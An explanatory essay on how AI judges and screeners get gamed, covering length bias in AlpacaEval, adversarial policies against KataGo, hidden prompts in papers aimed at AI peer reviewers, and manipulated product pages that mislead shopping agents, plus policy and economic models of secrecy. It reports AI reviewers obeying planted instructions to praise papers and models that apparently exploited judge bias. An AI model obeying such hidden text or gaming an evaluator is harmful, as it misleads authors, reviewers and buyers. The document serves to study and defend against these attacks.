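AlpacaEval is a leaderboard that scores chatbots on their answers to 805 instructions. A language model based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline model's, and the chatbot's score is its win rate. This judge tended to pick longer answers. AlpacaEval's makers knew this but left it alone because people had shown a similar preference in their data. Once developers were competing for places, it became clear that longer answers could raise a chatbot's score far more than they probably would with human judges.

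Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. When they told it to be concise, its score fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. They then used a regression to predict the judge's choices from three terms:

P(judge prefers the chatbot's answer) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

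Here logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The model term represents the chatbot's overall quality compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some tasks being harder than others. The length term depends on how much longer the chatbot's answer is than the baseline's, and it levels off when the difference is large. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating gives the corrected score, which estimates how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long. If the length term is 0.5 and the other two add up to zero, the judge prefers the chatbot 62% of the time, and the corrected figure is 50%.

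After the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same requests. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.07). The correction had less effect on some other models. For an older version of GPT-4, it narrowed the gap between concise and detailed answers only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points. Some of that gap may be legitimate, since a more detailed answer can be better.

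The models that lost the most places were open ones whose developers had trained them on judgments of which answers were better. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the bias. It could also have happened if the training had made the models wordy without anyone trying to game the leaderboard. Either way, the leaderboard's makers had left a known weakness alone until competition showed how much it mattered. This is one of the better examples of gaming leading to a correction. The makers were well placed to fix the problem because they controlled the score, could measure length exactly and had human votes to check the result against. Employers who use résumé screeners rarely have a comparable check.

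They also anticipated that a developer could game the correction by making a chatbot cut its answers short on tasks it does badly. The regression would then attribute the bad results to length and raise the chatbot's score. To prevent this, they limited how much the length term could explain.

Other researchers adopted the corrected score, and *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training methods, treats it as the second version of AlpacaEval. But the score could still be gamed somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers moved one model's corrected score from 23% to 29% just by changing the answer length they requested. The correction also didn't change the judge, so anyone who uses the same model to compare answers without the correction still gets its bias toward longer answers.

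### A Go program that kept losing to the same trick

Retraining a model should come closer to removing a quirk than adjusting its scores does. Some of the most thorough tests of this come from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network as often as it needed.

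The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule against early passing, which blocked only that trick. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games, but a new attacker trained against the patched program found a much deeper weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The new attacker lost to amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a strength well above the best humans.

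Other Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People were much better at adapting the attack to other programs. A Go expert on the team learned it from the attacking program's games and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help, and other players used it against several more programs.

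Players had used KataGo since 2019 without revealing these weaknesses, which researchers found through a deliberate search. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited them before. Most players used KataGo to practice and to analyze games, so they had little to gain from tricking it.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Online players found other versions of the trick, and the developer added those positions too. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a retrained KataGo from May 2023.

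Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defenses. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and retraining KataGo. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. They trained a new attacker against each program, and all the attackers in the table used some form of the ring trick. The middle column shows how much the program searched before each move.

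| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions in its training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular ring positions without learning the general principle. Human players found the differences between the attacks subtle and could defend against all of them about equally well.

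Retraining did make attacks take more computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo. Another attacker, trained separately, won 81% of games when the final program did 512 steps of search per move but only 4% when it did 4,096. The extra effort can be enough to put off an exploiter who has little to gain, but it would matter less to a seller who can test a new product title for a few cents. The tests end with the May 2024 version, so today's KataGo may be harder to beat.

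### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review submitted papers, and some reviewers give the job to a chatbot. In the blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, the statistician Andrew Gelman traces the idea of hiding instructions for these chatbots to a social-media post and a research paper from late 2024. Both were meant to expose the weakness, but by July 2025 other authors were exploiting it. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, called the tactic an obvious extension of the résumé trick.

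*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 papers on a public preprint site that contained hidden prompts for AI reviewers. Ten told the model to write a positive review. Three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention, such as minor formatting problems. Some people defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defense because a real trap would ask for something that didn't help the author, such as a review of a different paper.

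Conferences first responded with rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared in 2025 that hiding a prompt to get a favorable review was misconduct, even though it had banned reviewers from using AI. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML compared this to bribing a reviewer who isn't allowed to take bribes. ICML does accept hidden prompts that detect AI use. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), another large conference, ICLR, also classified hidden instructions as misconduct for 2026. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML can reject offenders' papers and share their names with other conferences and journals that ask.

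These rules may deter authors, but they don't change the models. In tests for *SafeReview* (2026), hidden prompts raised AI reviewers' average rating from 5.72 to 7.33. The increase was 0.31 points for one system and 4.26 for an older Gemini model.

For its 2026 conference, ICML used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who relied on AI. For each paper, the organizers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to use both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked every flagged review. The organizers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.01%.

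They caught 506 people, who had written 795 reviews with AI, and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among them. (Authors must often supply a reviewer to have their own paper considered.) The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, but some reviewers were allowed limited use of AI, so the share among reviewers who had agreed not to use it must be higher. The method was also easy to get around, and the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

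The organizers' hidden instruction worked because models still obeyed hidden text. In the organizers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The tests took place months after the press had reported the authors' hidden prompts. The results don't prove that the same models would have obeyed an order to praise a paper, since adding two phrases is harmless and a model might refuse the more suspicious request.

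NeurIPS, another large AI conference, did something similar in 2026, hiding prompts in papers to catch AI-written reviews, but this had side effects. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. He withdrew the rejection after finding a prompt in a second paper. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. The phrases used to identify AI reviews included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write without AI. A reviewer who learned the phrases could also delete them.

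Dishonest authors have used hidden text to get praise from AI models, and conference organizers now use it to catch reviewers who break the rules. If developers trained their models to ignore hidden text, neither use would work, so organizers have less reason to press for that repair.

Some conferences are also starting to allow AI reviewing that they control. Lin reports that AAAI, another AI conference, has given every paper an AI review alongside the human ones since its 2026 conference. These reviews contain no scores, so a hidden instruction to give a high score has no effect, though an instruction to praise the paper might still work. NeurIPS's *AI Reviewing Experiment* gives some reviewers an AI assistant inside the conference's own reviewing system. A conference that runs the AI itself can strip hidden text from papers before the model processes them, which it can't do when a reviewer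 uploads a PDF to a private chatbot.

It is hard to tell whether authors have stopped hiding prompts. Lin's count of 18 includes only papers whose authors left the text in a public version, and others could have removed it after review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 publications and official records and found much better evidence of manipulation and new rules than of how people behaved once the rules were in place.

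## Whether keeping selection criteria secret helps

ICML's hidden phrases could catch only reviewers who didn't look for them. Many gatekeepers also rely on secrecy. An employer that publishes how it scores résumés helps applicants tailor their résumés to the formula. But if it hides the formula, outsiders can't check whether it is sensible, lawful or fair, and the only ones with a reason to study it may be those who want to exploit it.

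### A cost to weigh or an excuse for secrecy

In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) treat gaming as one problem among several. They define it as changing what a decision rule measures without changing what the rule is meant to estimate. Strapping a fitness tracker to a dog to get a better rate from a health insurer is gaming, but taking up running for the same reason is not.

Gaming usually makes decisions less accurate, and it favors people with the time, money and willingness to do it. It also gives people some control over how others judge them, which Bambauer and Zarsky count as a benefit. Secrecy is one possible response, but a decision-maker can also collect more data, make the rule more complex, change it often, or rely on things that people can't easily change, such as their zip code. These measures have drawbacks too. For example, a good applicant can do little about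 a zip code that counts against them.

Makers of fitness trackers improved the sensors to defeat people who attached the devices to pets and machines. This also made the trackers less likely to count steps that honest users hadn't taken. Gaming therefore led the makers to fix a cause of the false counts, which keeping the counting method secret would not have done.

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that companies and governments overstate the threat of gaming. According to the paper, disclosing a decision rule does harm only if the rule relies on something loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about, and people would gain enough from changing that thing to make the effort worthwhile. They must also know enough about how the rule combines its inputs, and the change must not make them more deserving. Decision-makers may have other motives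 for secrecy, such as hiding bias or careless design, so Cofone and Strandburg want outsiders to examine decision-makers' warnings about gaming closely.

People can't exploit some kinds of information at all. Suppose a parole board wants to know who will commit a violent crime, but its software predicts who will be arrested again for any offense. A prisoner can't use that fact to get a better score, but the public can object that some people are more likely to be arrested because of where they live or their race. Cofone and Strandburg therefore think decision-makers should generally disclose what their software predicts, even when they have good reason to keep the formula secret.

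### Empty signals and real improvement

How people respond to a published criterion depends largely on the easiest way to meet it. If a lender reveals that it values paying debts on time, applicants may start paying on time, which makes them better borrowers. If an employer reveals that its screener counts skills, applicants may just list more of them. An employee who hears that the boss plans to promote a hard worker may improve temporarily, working hard until the promotion and then slacking off.

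Suppose an employer scores applicants from 0 to 10 on a supervised work test and on a list of skills that the applicants write themselves. Applicants need a weighted average of 6 to get an interview, which is worth $50 to them. Raising the skills score by a point costs $1 in effort. Raising the test score by a point through cheating costs $40. A weak applicant starts with a 3 on both.

If the two scores count equally, the applicant can raise the list to 9 for $6 and get the interview. If the test counts for 80% and the list for 20%, a perfect list raises the average only to 4.4. The applicant would also need two more points on the test, for a total cost of $87, so gaming is no longer worthwhile. The employer could safely publish this second formula, because an applicant who responded by learning the job and doing better on the test would be a better candidate.

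Cofone and Strandburg suggest that decision-makers can often reveal which features they use without revealing the weights, as banks do. This works well when changing a feature is expensive or people can't tell which change would help. But it wouldn't protect the employer's first formula much, because the weak applicant could fill the skills list for $7 without knowing its weight. That would be worth trying if it had more than a 14% chance of securing the interview.

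### Giving less weight to what people can fake

Ignoring the skills list completely would also discard what honest applicants put there. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much weight to give such a signal. In their model, people differ in true quality, η, and in gaming ability, γ. The decision-maker sees only

*x* = η + *m*βγ

where β is the weight that the decision-maker gives the signal and *m* measures how easy the signal is to manipulate. A larger weight encourages more gaming, which makes the signal less informative. The decision-maker estimates quality as β*x* plus a constant and wants the smallest average squared error.

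Suppose quality and gaming ability are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and *m*² is 0.875. The error is then (1 − β)² + 0.875β⁴. The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in quality, and the second is the noise from gaming. The nonzero weights below come from Frankel and Kartik's illustration, and the errors come from this formula.

| How the decision-maker sets the weight | Weight | Error |
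|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 0 | 1.000 |
| Fits it to data from before anyone gamed the signal | 1 | 0.875 |
| Refits it until it stops changing | 0.7 | 0.300 |
| Deliberately keeps it lower | 0.6 | 0.273 |

Refitting removes most of the error in this example, but it doesn't reach the best weight. At 0.6, people game the signal less, so refitting to new data would raise the weight to about 0.75. The decision-maker has to keep it at 0.6, because a higher weight would bring the gaming back.

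Competition makes this restraint difficult. A bank that gives credit data less weight than current data justify will lose out to banks that don't, and its restraint will have little effect on applicants, who respond to what most banks do. A shared model could in principle make restraint easier, because its developer could keep the weight low for all its users.

The result assumes that manipulation never improves anyone, that the decision-maker uses a linear rule, and that people know how strongly the rule responds to the signal. It also covers only the accuracy of decisions, not the effort people waste on gaming. Where these assumptions roughly hold, a decision-maker can reduce gaming without hiding anything.

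### When uncertainty reduces gaming

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, make a stronger case for keeping people uncertain. They consider a worker who has two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. The employer wants both done, but the worker would rather concentrate on the easier one. If the worker doesn't know which task will earn the larger reward, neglecting either is risky.

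Suppose a worker has ten hours, and each hour earns 1.2 points on task A or 1 point on task B. If both tasks count equally, the worker will spend all ten hours on A. Now suppose the employer will toss a coin after the work is done and count only one task. Ten hours on A would earn 12 points or nothing, while five hours on each would earn 6 or 5. Spending all ten hours on A still earns more on average, 6 points compared with 5.5, but a cautious worker may prefer to split the time.

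The method depends on people disliking risk, and it imposes that risk on honest workers too. It also depends on people having to choose between tasks. An applicant who can add keywords, copy the job advertisement and have a chatbot rewrite the résumé in ten minutes will do all three, so uncertainty about which one counts won't help the employer much.

### When secrecy makes decisions worse

People usually try to work out a secret rule from what happened to others. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, extended the game of strategic classification to cover this. A firm builds a rule that allows for gaming by people who know it, but then keeps the rule secret. Applicants look at other people's features and results, guess the rule, and change their own features to satisfy the guess. The researchers define the price of opacity as

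err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

where *f* is the firm's rule and *f̂* is the applicants' guess. The first term is the firm's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means that the firm would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

In this model, secrecy can change a decision only from pass to fail. Suppose the open rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, and secrecy causes another 12% of applicants to fail. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be people the open rule wrongly accepted, so at least 7 must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points. More generally, secrecy raises the error rate whenever it changes more than twice as many decisions as the open rule gets wrong. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing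 that secrecy can raise the error rate in this kind of game.

Secrecy can increase errors because the firm expects gaming and sets a high bar. Even good applicants must then make some effort to clear it, and they may not know how. The researchers measured this effect by simulating applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few other people's results, and by about 4 points even when they had seen 4,096. The errors were measured against Prosper's own risk ratings, not against whether borrowers repaid their loans.

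The researchers also used the social network of Prosper's users to simulate what each person could learn from friends and friends of friends. In the simulation, one borrower would have got a loan with her true details. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and lost the loan. Secrecy can hurt people who have few contacts or unrepresentative ones, even if they are good borrowers.

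The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy improves decisions. This could happen if a firm knew exactly how applicants would guess its rule and designed the rule for those guesses, although Ghalme and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Their results give good reason to doubt that secrecy automatically protects accuracy. They are weaker evidence about résumé tricks, because most applicants who hide text or use a chatbot aren't trying to reconstruct a formula from their friends' results.

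### Rehearsing against a public model

In all these models, the decision-maker knows the rule and could publish it. But even if the developer of a large language model published all its parameters, readers couldn't tell from them why the model ranked one résumé above another.

Exploiters don't need to understand how a model works to game it. A seller can have one model rewrite a listing and another rank the results, then keep the versions that rank highest. Cofone and Strandburg had expected complexity to make machine-learning systems hard to game, because people would have to understand how many features combine and then change several of them together. They also wrote that deep-learning systems that process raw data were rarely used for decisions about individuals, which is no longer a safe assumption now that language models read résumés.

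Bambauer and Zarsky point out that keeping a rule secret sometimes requires making it harder for people to test the system and learn how it works. A shop can limit how often anyone queries its own shopping agent, but sellers can still practice on the same underlying model if its developer sells access to everyone.

Companies already do this kind of testing for AI answers. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined the websites and technical blogs of four GEO firms, Profound, Goodie, AirOps and AthenaHQ. These firms write many versions of the questions customers might ask, submit them to live AI systems, and record which brands and pages appear in the answers. They then produce content for those questions and place it on sites the systems tend to cite. Because these accounts come from the firms themselves, they are better evidence of the firms' methods than of their success.

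A job applicant can test a résumé on an employer's private screening system only by applying. If the screener runs on a public model, the applicant can compare ten versions on that model in minutes. The test is imperfect because the employer's instructions, parser and cutoff score are still hidden, and the applicant may have to guess which model the employer uses. But leading models tend to produce similar judgments, so testing on the wrong one may still help.

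Keeping selection criteria secret deters exploiters less when the model is public, but it blocks outside scrutiny just as much. To check an employer's complete system for bias, researchers still need its records of who applied and whom it rejected, which exploiters don't need.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 5 of the EU's platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since 2020, requires online marketplaces and search engines to describe the main factors in their rankings and explain their relative importance. They don't have to reveal their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let people deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. A general concern about gaming doesn't meet that standard. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same material.

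The EU AI Act classes AI systems that screen job applicants as high-risk. Suppliers will have to document how these systems work and give employers instructions for using them. Employers will have to tell applicants when they use one. Regulators can demand the documentation, but applicants won't see most of it. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

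New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgment. Employers must have an independent auditor check these tools for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using a tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. This resembles the partial disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend, since candidates learn what the tool assesses but not how much weight it gives each factor.

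The required audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. It doesn't have to cover age, and it doesn't test whether applicants can game the tool. Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

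Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The judge did not decide whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

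In January 2026 two job seekers sued another hiring-software company, Eightfold, in a California court. They argue that its assessments of applicants are consumer reports, like those from credit agencies, so Eightfold should tell applicants about the reports and let them see and correct them. Eightfold disputes the claims. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could find and correct mistakes in their own reports without necessarily learning how the software scores everyone.

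### Checking without publishing

A confidential auditor who can see the criteria, the résumés and the rejected applicants can look for bias without showing anyone else how to game the screener. Courts can arrange something similar by letting each side's experts examine software under a confidentiality order. But the public has to trust the auditor, who may be working for the company that made or uses the tool. The auditor also finds only the problems they look for, and publishing the criteria would let anyone look for others.

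Another option is to give rejected people reasons. US credit law already requires lenders to do this when they refuse a loan. In the earlier hiring example, the employer could safely tell the weak applicant that the work test had gone badly, because a better score would be hard to fake. Telling the applicant that their skills list was too short would encourage them to pad it.

Each reason also reveals a little of the rule, and people can combine what they learn. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Such projects can make gaming easier, but they also help honest borrowers who have no well-informed friends.

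Reasons are less useful when a language model writes them, because they may not describe what determined the result. Wen and colleagues make this point about AI answers, where the same hidden process produces both the recommendation and the explanation. They propose that AI systems let users trace claims to the passages they came from and switch to an answer based on separately retrieved evidence. They also want regulators to require a general description of which sources are eligible, how the system filters them, and how it chooses citations. GEO firms could learn something from these disclosures, but they already gather much of this through repeated testing.

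Wen and colleagues also want AI systems to label answers that rely on sources with a commercial interest. To avoid mislabeling honest pages, the systems would add a label only when there was a clear sign of that interest, such as an affiliate link or a link tagged as sponsored. But promoters who hide their interest don't leave such signs, so labels could put openly commercial pages at a disadvantage and reward concealment, which the researchers already see as a problem in this market. They also propose that platforms demote or exclude sources that promote products covertly, but platforms would first have to find those sources.

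Outsiders can do some of this work without seeing inside the system. Wen and colleagues suggest asking several AI systems a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks, with weekly follow-ups, and recording the answers and citations. They estimate that the audit would cost about $50–$300. It would need several wordings of each question, because in all 30 pairs of questions in their own small test, rewording the question changed which websites the Gemini models cited.

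These audits can show that a brand has suddenly become more prominent, but not whether it did so by gaming the system or by improving its product. To tell which, researchers would need more information from the platforms. Wen and colleagues propose giving researchers controlled access for testing and summary data on which sources the system can retrieve, while keeping the ranking details private.

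## Who pays while a weakness is exploited and when it is fixed

When a seller games a shopping agent or an applicant games a résumé screener, other people lose sales, money, time or interviews. Some of these losses begin with the exploitation, and others only when a company tries to stop it. A loss can lead to a fix only if someone who can make the fix or press for it learns of the loss.

| Who loses | What they lose | Who can see the loss |
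|---|---|---|
| Rivals who don't game | Sales, readers or interviews | The rivals, though seldom its cause |
| Users | Money and time spent on worse products and answers | The users, if the fault shows after they buy |
| Deployers | Bad hires, returned goods, departing customers | The deployers, except for the better options they passed over |
| Volunteer moderators and editors | Hours of checking and deleting | The volunteers, who can't change the AI system |
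| Honest people after a fix | Places, income, or the cost of meeting a stricter standard | Almost nobody, because a wrongful rejection looks like any other |

### Rivals and small sellers

In the mock-shop experiment, a new title raised one desk pad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. The other seven products therefore lost about 3 points each on average. A seller who loses 3 points may notice, but a competitor's discount or a model update could have the same effect. The shop has the sales records that would show the cause, but its total sales may not have changed, so it has little reason to look.

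Small sellers may find it harder to respond. Suppose testing titles costs $500 a month and each lamp earns $5 before that cost. A seller of 10,000 lamps a month spends 5 cents per lamp on testing, while a seller of 100 lamps spends $5 and has no profit left. Cheap chatbots narrow this gap for product descriptions, since a one-sentence request to GPT-5 did better than more elaborate instructions in the E-GEO experiments. They help less with methods that require paying people to post or using accounts with a long history.

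### Users of recommendation agents

Most GEO tests measure whether a product becomes more visible, which is weak evidence of whether buyers end up worse off. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm more directly. The researchers wrote 600 shopping requests in six categories, including baby monitors, office chairs and air purifiers, and used ChatGPT's shopping tool to collect products and web pages for each. GPT-5.5 then split each request into firm requirements and preferences, which gave the researchers a reference ranking of the products.

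For each request, they picked three products that were not the best choice and rewrote one seller's page at a time, leaving all the other pages truthful. Some rewrites claimed a feature that the product lacked, and others left out a limitation or presented the seller's page as an independent buyer's guide. The table shows how often the promoted product reached the model's top three, averaged over the eight most realistic kinds of rewrite. The last column shows the results with the most effective of five defenses, which told the model to check important claims against conflicting evidence before ranking the products.

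| Model | Truthful rewrite | Manipulative rewrite | Manipulative rewrite, best defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger model, did little better without a defense, with a rise from 4.6% to 72.6%. Telling the models to ignore instructions in the pages hardly helped, because most of the rewrites changed the evidence instead of adding instructions. Asking the models for reasons and citations sometimes made the results worse. On Gemma, it cut the share of top-three lists that included one of the best products from 68% to 50%.

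How much a user loses depends on whether they read the whole list. Without any defense, manipulation lowered the share of lists that had one of the best products in the top three by only 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on the three models in the table. A careful reader could usually still find a good product. But the first product broke at least one of the user's firm requirements in 76–91% of cases, compared with 17–41% after a truthful rewrite. Someone who lets an agent buy its first choice would therefore be much more likely to end up with an unsuitable product.

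Exploiters didn't cause all of this, since the first choice broke a firm requirement in 23–39% of cases even with the original pages. The experiment showed the model the manipulated page every time, so it doesn't measure how often real shoppers meet such pages. GPT-5.5 wrote both the manipulative pages and the reference labels, although people checked the labels in 60 cases.

Buyers can notice some of these losses. A parent who asked for a baby monitor that works without Wi-Fi but was sold one that needs it will find out when it arrives, and will probably return it to the shop rather than complain to the company that trained the model. But a buyer may never find out that an air purifier is too weak for the bedroom.

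### Deployers and legal liability

When a gamed résumé pushes another applicant off the shortlist, the employer may eventually notice that it hired the wrong person, but it never learns how good the excluded applicant was. It therefore underestimates its loss and has less reason to pay for a better screener.

Legal liability can shift a loss to a company that can prevent it. The German ruling on AI Overviews shifts it to Google, which controls both the summaries and the search results behind them. Responsibility is harder to assign for a résumé screener, which involves an applicant, an employer, a software firm and a model developer. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday is about discrimination, so even if he wins, that may not help an applicant who lost an interview because of someone else's hidden keywords. That applicant would also first have to discover that this had happened.

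### Volunteers who clear up planted text

Forum moderators can see gaming that AI companies may miss. Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that r/biohackers moderators blamed planted posts in their forum on sellers of peptides and hormone therapy. Jacobs's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* describes how the posts work. Someone asks a vague question sure to start an argument, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation, and others then mention a brand in the replies. The accounts often have ordinary posting histories, and some belong to real people whom companies have paid.

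The moderators' ban covers only new standalone posts, so members can still discuss these treatments in weekly threads. One moderator told reporters that spotting planted posts had become largely "pattern recognition" and that the risk of punishing innocent members was "very real".

Finding a planted comment takes much longer than writing one. Suppose a promoter writes a comment in one minute, a moderator takes three minutes to check a suspicious one, and one in ten suspicious comments is planted. Moderators then spend 30 minutes for every planted comment they find. Clearing one forum may not be enough. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* reports that in the Cornell Tech experiments, spreading the same message over several sources got an invented product into as many as 62% of answers.

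Reddit's automated systems do part of the work, detecting about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to company figures cited in Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities*. Those figures cover all kinds of spam, so they don't show how much of it targets AI answers. Reddit also licenses its content to companies including OpenAI and Google, which gives it a commercial reason to keep that content trustworthy. The moderators are volunteers and have no such income.

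IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* reports an estimate that AI wrote about 20% of new Wikipedia articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. The estimate comes from a detection company working with Ellia Lebleu, an editor who helped found a clean-up project. She says citations often don't support the text they are attached to, so editors have to open the sources to check. This is good evidence that AI-written text creates work for volunteers, but it doesn't show how many of the people who posted it wanted to influence AI answers.

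### When a higher bar makes qualified people pay

Some losses begin with the repair. A gatekeeper that expects people to inflate their scores can demand a higher score, so that a little gaming is no longer enough. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, examined what this costs people who deserve to pass. They define the social burden of a decision rule *f* as

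B(*f*) = average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost *c*(*x*, *x*′) of reaching some *x*′ that *f* accepts

where *x* stands for a person's present features. The cost is zero for anyone who already passes. It counts in the average even if the person would decide that passing isn't worth the money.

Suppose three qualified applicants score 54, 66 and 78 on an employer's screener, and raising a score by one point costs $10. With a cutoff of 60, only the applicant who scored 54 has to pay, and the social burden is $60 / 3 = $20. If the employer raises the cutoff to 72, two applicants have to pay, one $180 and the other $60, and the burden rises to $80.

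The employer may still have a good reason to raise the cutoff. If an interview is worth $150 to each applicant, an unqualified applicant with a score of 50 can afford to raise it to 65, which passes the old cutoff but not the new one. But the qualified applicant with a score of 54 can afford to raise it only to 69, so the new cutoff keeps that person out too.

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general under their assumptions. The main assumption is that looking more qualified always takes effort or money, and takes more the further one goes. If a decision-maker gains accuracy by moving away from the cutoff that would be best without gaming, the social burden must rise. They recommend a cutoff between that one and the one that is most accurate when people game the system, depending on the setting. After a natural disaster, for example, an aid agency loses supplies to people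 who game its system, but a very strict rule would demand the most effort from people who need help and are least able to prove it.

The conflict may be worse for résumé screeners than in the model. A dishonest applicant can add hidden keywords with almost no effort, while an honest one may need a course or a certificate to gain the same points. A higher cutoff would then do little to stop the gaming, and most of the burden would fall on honest applicants.

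### When gaming costs some people more than others

The burden also differs between groups. If every improvement costs one group κ times as much as another, and qualified people in both groups start with the same features, the difference in burden is (κ − 1) × B, where B is the burden on the group with lower costs. In the example above, a group that pays $20 a point instead of $10 has a burden of $40 instead of $20 at the old cutoff and $160 instead of $80 at the new one, so the gap grows from $20 to $80.

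A gap between groups can grow even when raising a score is equally hard for both. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A larger share of these Black borrowers would therefore need to raise their scores to pass a higher cutoff. The scores are real, but the researchers made an assumption about how hard they are to raise.

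Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan studied who gets wrongly accepted or rejected when costs differ. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, group B is at a disadvantage because, for any increase in score from *x* to *y*,

*c*_A(*y*) − *c*_A(*x*) ≤ *c*_B(*y*) − *c*_B(*x*)

so the same increase never costs B less than it costs A. Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, and the decision-maker has to use the same cutoff for both groups. With a single score, any cutoff worth using makes mistakes in only two ways. It accepts unqualified members of A, who can cheaply reach it, and it rejects qualified members of B, who can't.

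The researchers show that trying to help B by paying part of its costs, for instance by subsidizing test preparation, can leave both groups worse off. In their example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Members of A are qualified if they score at least 0.4 and members of B if they score at least 0.3, because B's disadvantages lower their scores for the same ability. The cost functions are *c*_A(*x*) = 8√*x* + *x* and *c*_B(*x*) = 12√*x*.

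| | No subsidy | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their costs that members of B pay | 100% | 55.8% |
| Cutoff that suits the decision-maker best | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Unqualified members of A who get in | Those from 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
| Qualified members of B who don't | None | Those from 0.3 to 0.348 |

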